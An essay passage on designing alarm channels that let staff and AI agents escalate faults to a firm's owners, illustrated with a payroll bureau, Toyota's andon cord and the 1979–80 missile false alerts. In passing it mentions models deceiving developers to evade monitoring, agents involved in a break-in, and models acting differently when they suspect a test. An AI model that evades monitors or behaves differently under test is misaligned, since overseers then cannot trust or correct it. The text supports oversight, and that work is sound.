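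Delivery must not wait for anyone's approval. The people in between get their copy at the same time and can add a comment, such as "we have stopped these payments and are calling the bank", which then follows the alarm. They should not be able to hold, close or reclassify the alarm. Where recovery times apply, a timer sends the alarm on, so a manager who does nothing cannot hold it back the way Hale in effect held back the first request for pictures. If there are too many alarms for the owners to check for accuracy themselves, the person who screens them should work for the owners, not for the managers whose teams the alarms concern.

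Finally, the sender needs proof that the alarm arrived. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued late into the evening for a delay, and NASA's managers told him that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. According to the Online Ethics Center, he found out at the launch that Reinartz had not told other NASA officials about the engineers' objections. If he had known at midnight, he would have had more than eleven hours to telephone Aldrich himself.

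The receipt should therefore come from the owners' end, with a digital signature that a supervising agent cannot forge. It should give the alarm's number and the time an owner opened it. Any later decision should carry the same number, so that nobody mistakes the answer to one request for the answer to another, as Rocha's team did. If no receipt comes back within a few minutes, the software should send the alarm again by a different means, such as an automated telephone call, and then to the next person on the list.

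An AI agent may have finished its task and shut down before the receipt arrives, so the software that runs the agents has to wait for the receipt instead and keep trying to deliver the alarm until somebody with the authority to act has opened it.

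## Choosing who receives an alarm and what they must do

An alarm can be delivered and still fail if the recipient can't or doesn't act on it. Suppose that at 4 p.m. on a Friday, one of the payroll bureau's agents starts sending wages to accounts that are not on the client's list, making six wrong payments an hour. The owners would tolerate ten in total, so somebody has to stop the agent by 5:40. That person must have the authority to stop it, be available in time, understand enough to choose a response, and have a duty to answer.

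The person who receives an alarm needs the authority to act on it and must be available in time. If the alarm goes to a weekend supervisor who needs the operations manager's permission to pause an agent, and the manager is on a flight, the agent keeps making wrong payments until the manager lands. Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. An alarm sent to an owner with full authority also fails if the owner is at the theatre until 9 p.m., because the agent will have made 30 wrong payments by then.

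An owner who answers at once but knows little about payroll may not dare to pause the agent, since that might leave 200 people without their wages, and may phone around for advice until six o'clock. Another might panic and shut down all forty agents. The duty to answer is the easiest of the four to forget. If both owners receive the alarm and neither has to respond, each may assume the other is dealing with it.

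The bureau should therefore put one named person on duty at a time and give that person a deadline to stop the work, let it continue and write down why, or hand the alarm to someone else who agrees to take it. The sender should hear which option the recipient chose.

Someone must be on call whenever the agents are working, including at night. If the two owners split the week, each is on call for 84 hours. If each answers within ten minutes 70 per cent of the time, calling both raises the chance of an answer to 91 per cent, and adding a deputy with the same authority raises it to 97. These figures assume that their absences are unrelated, but at 3 a.m. all three are probably asleep, so the bureau also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

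### The andon cord

Toyota's assembly lines have such a rule. Workers can pull an overhead cord or push a button to signal a problem, and the signal lights up a board called an andon, from the Japanese word for a paper lantern. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's own description of the procedure:

1. A worker who notices something wrong pulls the cord.
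2. A numbered lamp on the board shows the team leader which station needs help.
3. The line keeps moving while the team leader hurries over and helps to fix the problem.
4. If they have not fixed it when the car reaches the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, the line stops.

Pulling the cord gives the team leader a chance to solve the problem before the line stops, a delay that descriptions often leave out. Toyota UK's *Andon* first says that a pull halts production automatically, but the company explained the delay in reply to a reader's question. According to The Systems Thinker (2010), the leader has about a minute, after which the problem can escalate until the plant manager comes to the spot.

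According to the booklet, the line stops unless somebody solves the problem, even if the team leader is late or absent. But at the payroll bureau, the agent carries on paying when the owner is absent. The bureau can copy Toyota by having its software pause the agent if nobody answers by the deadline.

Stopping at the fixed position lets every station finish its job, so no parts are left half-fitted. A payment agent should likewise finish the payment it is making and stop before the next one, unless the current payment is the problem.

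Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces the method to an automatic loom that Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota group, completed in 1924. The loom stopped itself when it detected certain faults, so one person could look after several, a little like overseeing a fleet of agents.

John Shook, who worked for Toyota, helped train the American staff of NUMMI, a California car plant that Toyota and General Motors ran jointly from the 1980s. His *How NUMMI Changed Its Culture* (2009) describes the cord as management's promise that a team leader will come within the job cycle, which was about a minute. When GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it meant to give them an obligation to do so.

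Toyota staffs its lines so that someone is free to respond when a worker pulls the cord. In Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024), Jeffrey Liker, a University of Michigan emeritus professor who has written several books on Toyota, describes a typical group of 20 to 25 workers with four team leaders. On any day, two of the leaders work on the line and the other two stay off it to respond to cord pulls.

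### Plants where nobody pulled it

Schifferes (2007) reported in the BBC's *The triumph of lean production* that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Gemba Academy, citing the Kentucky plant's virtual tour, puts Toyota's figure at 5,000 pulls a day, or two or three for every vehicle. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different things, but both are at least a thousand times Ford's.

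Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Liker, who visited the Dearborn plant before it opened, calls that explanation superficial. He says Ford had spent eight to ten months training people there, with help from former Toyota staff, and had created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Weeks before the launch, layoffs at neighbouring plants let hundreds of workers with more seniority take the trained workers' jobs. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that made the same trucks without team leaders. The Kentucky plant did better, so Ford concluded that team leaders did not work.

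Liker believes the original plan would have succeeded but admits he cannot prove it. His account is one person's memory of events nearly two decades earlier, but it is more useful to a designer than "mistrust" as an explanation because it identifies what was missing. The plant had the cord and the lamps, but it had lost the people trained to use them and then the people whose job was to respond.

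Nobody seems to know whether Ford's workers use the cord more today. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, asked former Ford staff, and most said the company's culture improved under a chief executive who left in 2014 and then worsened again. But he notes in *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) that almost all of them had left Ford by 2008.

A team leader can also be present but too busy to come. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes a 2019 review by a worker at Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, who wrote that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers. One anonymous review shows little about the plant, but any firm can make the mistake of giving its responders other work they can't leave. If the bureau's owner on duty is also running Friday's payroll, the owner isn't free to respond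 to an alarm.

Fear keeps people from pulling the cord even where someone will come. Fujio Cho, the first president of the Georgetown plant, told Liker that his biggest surprise in America was that workers were afraid to use it. He went to the shop floor every day to tell them they would not get into trouble. Graban points out that a worker who pulls the cord faces any trouble immediately, while the harm from staying silent comes later and falls on somebody else. Whether a worker who turns out to be wrong, perhaps for the second time, pulls the cord again depends on how the supervisor reacts.

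The size of the response also affects whether people raise an alarm. In 1995, at another company's plant near Detroit, Shook saw a worker fit the wrong part to a car and realise it too late. The only way to report it was a red button 30 paces away that would have shut down the whole line, so the worker did nothing. A clerk at the bureau might also hesitate if every alarm stopped all forty agents. Clerks will find it easier to report a doubt if an alarm pauses only the agent it concerns.

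The NUMMI plant went from the worst quality in GM to the best within a year, with mostly the same workers. Shook credits the cord and the support behind it, but Toyota changed the managers, training and job design at the same time, so we can't tell from the plant's record how much the cord contributed. There is better evidence about what makes people use an alarm. Liker's and Cho's accounts both suggest that people use one when someone comes quickly and does not punish them for it. The recipient's first reply should therefore thank the sender and explain what will happen next, before anyone knows whether the alarm is true. Legal protection for reporters is useful, but it applies only after someone has punished them.

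### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Beer gave a four-minute missile warning as an example of a signal that should go straight to the top. The American warning system of his day shows what can go wrong if such a warning goes there directly.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected data from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and another was the Pentagon's. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, describe three levels of telephone conference for judging a warning:

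| Conference | Who took part | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 147 for possible threats, 3,703 routine |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | None |

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed data into NORAD's live displays during a test, and the same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. NORAD's officers later said they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

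The warning may have been within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski was about to telephone him when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its date is uncertain. Gates attributes the alert to an exercise tape, which fits November 1979, but the hour also fits a false alert in June 1980.

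That alert began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes they sent the bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and its duty officer called a conference and later raised it to a threat assessment. NORAD then confirmed that there was no attack, and the alert ended after 33 minutes. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault and produced another false alert. The crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes.

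The cause was a computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

Officers had three reasons to doubt the screens. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, adds that one display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The satellites and radars were probably the strongest check, because their readings reached the officers without passing through the faulty equipment.

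The repairs that followed the warning errors of 1979 and 1980 are a good example for anyone who builds an alarm. NORAD changed its test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning filled with zeros. It also gave its staff a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which they had not been able to see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, in most cases, he should compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' before alerting the crews. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, later judged that these changes should prevent similar errors.

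Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and taken no irrevocable step. But they worried that officers, who had coped well with the false data, might have been slower to recognise a real attack that came at the same time. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less reassured than the senators, and argued that officials might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been worse.

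### Pausing at once and deciding later

An unconfirmed alarm can probably bypass oversight when the response is easy to reverse. Strategic Air Command acted on an unconfirmed warning, and could start the engines in under two minutes because it could also switch them off again. The people between the screens and the President did useful work during the false warnings, and a direct line would have given Carter only a few minutes to judge a warning caused by a faulty chip.

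A firm can divide its alarm responses in the same way. Nobody should need permission or proof to pause an AI agent. An act that the firm cannot undo should wait for evidence from a second source. Suppose a response costs *c* whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. The response is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the alarm is true satisfies:

*p* > *c* ÷ *L*

If pausing a payment agent costs the bureau $500 in late work and would prevent $10,000 of losses if the alarm is true, the owners should pause it whenever the alarm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. Telling every client that a thief has their bank details might cost $150,000 in lost business and prevent $200,000 of losses, so the owners should do it only when the chance is more than 75 per cent. An alarm with an 18 per cent chance of being true therefore justifies pausing the agent but not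 telling the clients.

Many AI alarms leave a person no time to decide even whether to pause the agent. If an agent makes 60 wrong payments an hour, it reaches the owners' limit of ten in ten minutes, and an owner might need that long to find a laptop. In such cases, the software should pause the agent first, then ask the owner whether to resume. The pause gives people time to check the payments with the bank.

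A pause can also do harm, so the bureau needs a manual way to send urgent wages on payday. Outsiders may react to a pause as well. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and begin their own, and an official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen. If other firms' software depends on the bureau's agents, a sudden stop could set off alarms at those firms. Before relying on a pause, a firm should find out who else would notice it and what they would do.

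The bureau should also put one person in charge of ending a pause, state what evidence that person needs, and cancel any follow-up steps when the pause ends. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because a threat assessment conference was still under way and its procedures called for the aircraft to prepare.

### Getting the owners out again

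Beer thought the people who receive an alarm might become too absorbed in the problem. System Five, responsible for policy and identity, usually consists of people promoted from System Three, which runs daily operations. Beer describes them as uncomfortable in a role with no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong in operations, they dive into a problem they understand well, "never to emerge again". He thought this especially likely when System Four, which looks at the outside world and the future, was not working.

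He compared the result to a cat without a higher brain, which kicks when someone prods it but cannot plan or choose. At the payroll bureau, an owner who used to run the tax team might answer an alarm about the suspense account on Monday and still be correcting entries on Thursday. Meanwhile nobody decides whether to take on a large new client or prepares for a change in tax law. The operations manager also learns to wait for the owner.

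Beer based this on experience as a consultant and gives no figures for how often it happens. But an alarm channel gives owners a legitimate reason to step into operations, so a firm that installs one should limit what they do there:

- The owner decides whether to stop, slow or resume the work, and what risk the bureau will accept. The operations manager decides how to repair the fault, unless the alarm is about the manager.
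- Orders go through the people who run the team. Liker says that Toyota discourages senior managers from going around a supervisor to correct a worker, because the supervisor then never learns to solve the problem.
- The intervention ends after a fixed time, such as two hours. Extending it needs the other owner's agreement and a written reason.
- Only one owner intervenes at a time, and the other keeps working on policy.
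- If the same kind of alarm sounds a third time, the owners change a rule, a budget or a supplier instead of helping with a third repair.

The last rule gives System Five a task that belongs to it. Toyota does something similar lower in its hierarchy. If a team leader has not solved a problem within about five days, it goes to the group leader, who considers whether a policy is causing it.

It may also help to separate judging the alarm from choosing the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended this for missile attacks because both tasks would happen under extreme pressure and involve different considerations, though they admitted that the question had received little formal study. In the bureau, one person could check with the bank whether the payments were wrong while the owner on duty decided what to do about the agent. A firm with only one person awake at night cannot divide the work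 this way, which is another reason to make the first response a pause.

### When the alarm is about the recipient

If an alarm says that an owner has told an agent to pay a relative, that owner should not be the person who answers it. The channel needs a second address, and the firm has to choose it before anyone needs it. The main candidates differ in what they can do:

| Second address | Power to stop the work | Likely speed | Main weakness |
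|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Strong, if the board has delegated it | Hours with a member on call, otherwise weeks | Members may owe their seats to the person accused |
| Outside body, such as an auditor | Only what the firm has agreed in advance | Hours, if the contract requires it | The firm pays it and can replace it |
| Regulator | Only what the law provides | Usually days or longer | May need a breach of the law and will not know the firm's systems |

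A large company should normally send alarms to a committee of directors who are not its employees, with one of them always on call. A committee that only reads a quarterly summary has the authority to act on an alarm but is not available when one arrives. The chief executive should not be able to remove the committee's members or cut its budget alone.

The payroll bureau has no such board. An alarm about one owner can go to the other, but the co-owners of a small firm may be married or may both be involved. The outside auditor is the better second recipient. As an addition to the usual contract with the auditor, the owners can instruct their bank in advance to hold payments to unlisted accounts for 24 hours if the auditor asks. The auditor can then pause those payments without having to run a payroll.

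A regulator is the right recipient for an alarm when the whole leadership is involved or people outside the firm are in danger. But a regulator is a poor choice as the only second recipient, because many urgent faults break no law and few regulators could pause an agent the same afternoon.

Someone other than the recipient also has to decide whether an alarm concerns the recipient. A clerk or an AI agent should not have to work this out, since they may not know who approved a payment. It is simplest to send the few most serious kinds of alarm to both the owner and the auditor every time. The owner then knows that the auditor has the alarm too and is less tempted to ignore it. If the alarm names an owner, that owner's copy should wait, as a manager's would, until the auditor has secured the records.

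### Duties to report AI incidents to governments

For the largest AI developers, the law makes the state another recipient. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

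- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

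The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and state whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places much the same requirements on large developers but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

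Whether the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported depends on the definitions. It injured nobody, so only the item on deception could plausibly apply, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it did qualify, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to report under California's deadline and until 22 July under New York's, counting from its security alert on 19 July.

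A developer still needs a recipient inside the company who can stop the work, because even 72 hours is far too long for an urgent alarm and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to pause a model. These reports can help a state notice that several companies have had the same failure, and having to describe an incident to outsiders gives a developer a reason to investigate it properly. The payroll bureau has no duty under either law, but its contract can require its supplier to warn it of incidents that affect the model it uses.

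Some incidents may cross borders faster than any of these deadlines allow. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. That channel should improve on the exchange that followed the false warning of November 1979. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message of concern five days after the event, probably after reading about it in the press. American officials argued over the wording of a reply and delivered it on 4 December, and the Soviet side found it unsatisfactory. If an AI system in one country attacks computers in the other, each government will need a named official who can say within hours whether the attack was deliberate and who can order the system to stop.

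## Testing a channel that seldom sounds

Beer expected few alarms to reach the top of an organisation, because the levels below would normally have fixed the problem first. If the payroll bureau's owners have heard nothing for six months, their agents may be working well, or someone may have mistyped a phone number in May and every alarm since then has failed to reach them.

### What six months of silence means

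Suppose the owners start out 90 per cent confident that the channel works and expect one genuine alarm every two months. Six months should then bring three. If genuine alarms come at random but at a steady average rate, a working channel has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of carrying none in that time. A dead channel is certain to be silent. By Bayes' rule:

confidence after silence = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

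The owners should now think it more likely than not that the channel is dead. The answer changes a great deal if genuine alarms are rarer:

| Genuine alarms expected | Confidence after six silent months |
|---|---|
| One every two months | 31% |
| One a year | 85% |
| One every two years | 88% |
| One every five years | 89% |

If one alarm is expected every two years, confidence that the channel works would fall to 50 per cent only after more than four years without an alarm. A broken channel can therefore go unnoticed longest in firms where serious faults are rarest.

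The calculation assumes that the channel carries either every genuine alarm or none, that its condition did not change during the six months, and that it never sends false alarms. A false alarm would at least prove that the line works. If a healthy channel caught only half of the serious faults, confidence would fall to 67 per cent instead of 31. The expected rate of alarms is also a guess, so the silence may mean that the bureau is safer than its owners thought. A test signal takes a minute, so it is a much faster way to check the channel than more waiting.

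### Sending a marked signal from end to end

The cheapest test is a signal marked as a test, which starts where a real alarm would start and ends when the recipient responds.

America's Emergency Alert System shows why a test has to send the signal along the whole route. The system carries a message from the president through successive groups of radio and television stations. Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, noted that federal rules had long required weekly and monthly tests at state and local level, but did not provide for a national test until February 2011. In the first national test, on 9 November 2011, three of the 62 entry stations that received the signal did not pass it on, according to TV Technology's *Poor Audio, Gear Glitches Vexed Nationwide EAS Test*. At lower levels, 15 of 94 primary stations and 118 of 724 state relay stations failed.

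GAO's *Emergency Alerting* (2013) found that 82 per cent of the broadcasters and cable operators that reported their results had received the test alert, and 61 per cent had retransmitted it. More than a year after the reporting deadline, 39 per cent of participants had still not reported, so only half of all participants are known to have received the alert. Reception ranged from 6 per cent in Oregon to 100 per cent in Delaware. Repeated tests from one desk could miss a whole team that is cut off, so the bureau should test from every team and every kind of agent.

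Garbled audio and broken equipment caused some of the failures. Others came from outdated lists of which station each broadcaster should monitor. A new payroll agent could have the same problem if it inherited the phone number of an owner who has left. GAO warned that without regular national tests, no one could be sure the system would work, but the next one was not held until September 2016. In October 2023, 96.6 per cent of participants received the test.

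The bureau's test signal should use the same tool, account and phones as a real alarm, because a separate test route would show only that the test route works. The message should contain the word "test" and should not look like a blank alarm, which NORAD's test messages did in 1980. The signal should also lead to a change in the work, because, as Jarmak points out, a review can record a rejection without blocking the rejected action. To test this, the bureau can set up a dummy payment agent, have the owner press "pause", and check that the agent's next payment does not go out.

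### How many tests are enough

If a channel loses a share *f* of its signals, the chance that *n* tests in a row succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is about 10 per cent after 30 tests without a failure and about 1 per cent after 300. If one of the 30 tests fails, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

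At one test a week, 300 tests take nearly six years. Software can run one an hour and finish in under two weeks, but no owner should have to answer 24 test alarms a day. The bureau can therefore test the line as far as the owner's phone every hour, using a silent message, and test the owner's response once a month. Hourly tests also find a break sooner. With only monthly tests, a failure at a random moment goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average.

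The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred successes at 10 a.m. on weekdays are poor evidence that the channel will work at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The count also starts again whenever the model or phone system is replaced.

### Planting a fault without warning the staff

A signal marked as a test cannot show whether anyone would have raised the alarm, or what an owner would do if they didn't know it was a test. To find out, the bureau has to plant a realistic fault and wait.

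Many airports test their security officers every day with software that adds X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Real threats are so rare that officers get little practice with them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when half did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and became less willing to report a target, which also reduced their false alarms. Planted threats make targets less rare and give officers feedback that ordinary work seldom provides.

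Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers caught 88 per cent of planted threats. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. But 51 officers rated a sample of 600 planted images and found 34 per cent unrealistic, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not put it. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those in bags. The 88 per cent therefore probably overstates how many real threats officers would catch. The scores are better for comparing officers, since those who do well on planted images also tend to do well in certification tests.

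People who oversee AI agents may need such tests just as much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers plant flaws throughout their agents' work and measure the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, those reviewers read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week.

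*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), suggests mixing invented failures and replays of real near misses into the actions that people have to approve. For a replay, reviewers first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the firm then checks how often overseers reach it under a normal workload. The shortfall estimates how many errors come from haste and fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a missed fault with a break, a change of duties or retraining. They would also test agents, for example by asking one to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it cannot do the task.

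At the payroll bureau, the outside auditor should plant the faults, because the owners are among the people being tested. The auditor can invent a client whose wages go to an account the bureau controls. The auditor must also be reachable at any hour to call off the test. Suppose the auditor plants 20 faults over time. The agents notice 14 and report nine. Eight of those reports reach an owner, and an owner stops the work in time in six cases. The channel has worked 30 per cent of the time, though with only 20 cases the true rate could be from 12 to 54 per cent. In 11 of the 14 failures, no one sent a report, so the owners should improve the agents' instructions before they buy a louder phone alert.

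### Asking who would use the channel

Planted faults show that people stay silent, but not why. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) guides prosecutors in judging whether a company's safeguards are real. It includes questions on whether the company tests that employees know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company follows a report from start to finish.

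If a clerk knows the route but would not use it, the reason is probably fear of the consequences, and more training would not help. A willing clerk who cannot find the route needs only a better link. To distinguish these problems, the bureau can ask clerks to show how they would report a wrong payment at 9 p.m. on a Saturday, and ask in a survey with deniable answers whether they would really do it. Temporary staff should take part too, because they are the most likely to have missed the training.

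Agents can answer the same questions, and a wrong answer reveals a gap in their instructions. A right answer is weaker evidence because a model that can describe the reporting tool may still not use it, as Gomez's experiment showed.

### Tracing past incidents backwards

The U.S. Department of Justice also tells prosecutors to ask whether a company had earlier chances to detect misconduct, and why it missed them. A firm can ask the same about every serious fault it finds by tracing who knew, when, and whether they raised an alarm.

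Say a client complains on 20 March that the bureau has sent three employees' wages to the wrong accounts. The logs show that an agent noticed a mismatch in the names on 3 March. A clerk saw the same mismatch on 9 March and told the team leader, who meant to look into it. Nobody raised an alarm in the 17 days before the complaint. The agent needed an instruction that covered mismatched names, and the clerk needed to know that telling the team leader was not enough.

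*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a standard record for defects in AI-generated research work. It would include whether a person had reviewed the work, how much AI had helped with the review, and whether the defect was found during review, between review and use, or after use began. Defects that reviewers passed and someone else found later are the most informative for judging oversight. The paper rates the feasibility of collecting this information as only low to moderate, partly because people and AI systems often write the work together.

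Tracing starts from incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so it misses the rest. As a partial remedy, Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed work and having reviewers reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. Hindsight is another problem, because a mismatch that looks obvious on 20 March may have been one of forty on 3 March. People will also deny having known about a fault if admitting it could get them fired, so the owners should keep the exercise separate from discipline unless someone hid the fault deliberately.

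### What the tests cost

Every test uses some of the attention that real alarms need, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more cases to review can make a system less safe. If the bureau expects a genuine alarm every two months and the auditor plants a fault every month, up to two in three alarms will be tests, and an owner might reasonably assume that the next one is too. Planting one fault a quarter lowers that share to at most two in five, but planting 30 faults would then take seven and a half years. A small firm will never measure its channel precisely this way, although the bureaus in a franchise could pool their results.

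Staff and models may also recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both behave differently when they suspect one, so the results probably make the channel look better than it is. Replays of real near misses, with the names and sums changed, are harder to spot than invented faults. After each test, the auditor can ask the people involved whether they guessed it was a test, and compare those who did with those who didn't. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

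Of the harms testing can cause, lost trust is the hardest to repair. A clerk who stays late over a fault that turns out to be fake may not bother next time. Mitchell and colleagues describe planted errors as a form of workplace surveillance, because managers could use the results to judge individual employees. The bureau should tell everyone that tests happen, but not when, and keep individual results from line managers. It should never plant evidence against a real colleague. When someone reports a planted fault, the auditor should reveal the test as soon as the response is complete and thank them as warmly as if the fault were real.

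### Measures of a working channel

The definition of a measure can greatly change the result. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. The response took 18 minutes if measured to the start of the review, or nearly three hours if measured to the end of the run.

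Repeat use shows how reporters felt about the response to their first alarm. This measure works for people but not for AI agents that start each job with no memory of the last. It can include anonymous reporters if they keep the same private inbox. Someone who never reports again may have found no more faults, so the figure is most informative for people known to have found a second one.

Any of these measures can mislead once somebody's bonus depends on it, so the auditor should calculate them from the original log:

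| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known problems reported | Problems reported through the channel ÷ all problems found by any means, including planted ones | Carry out fewer audits, or plant faults that are easy to spot |
| Time to the recipient | From the first recorded sign of the fault until an owner opens the alarm | Start the clock when the report is filed, or have software open the alarm |
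| Time to a response | From when an owner opens the alarm until the work stops or the owner records a decision to continue | Count an acknowledgement as a response, or approve everything at once |
| Share of alarms that were true | True alarms ÷ all alarms checked, leaving out tests | Discourage people from reporting doubts, or record false alarms as "partly true" |
| Repeat use by the same reporter | Earlier reporters who report the next fault they meet ÷ earlier reporters known to have met one | Ask loyal staff to send in trivial reports |
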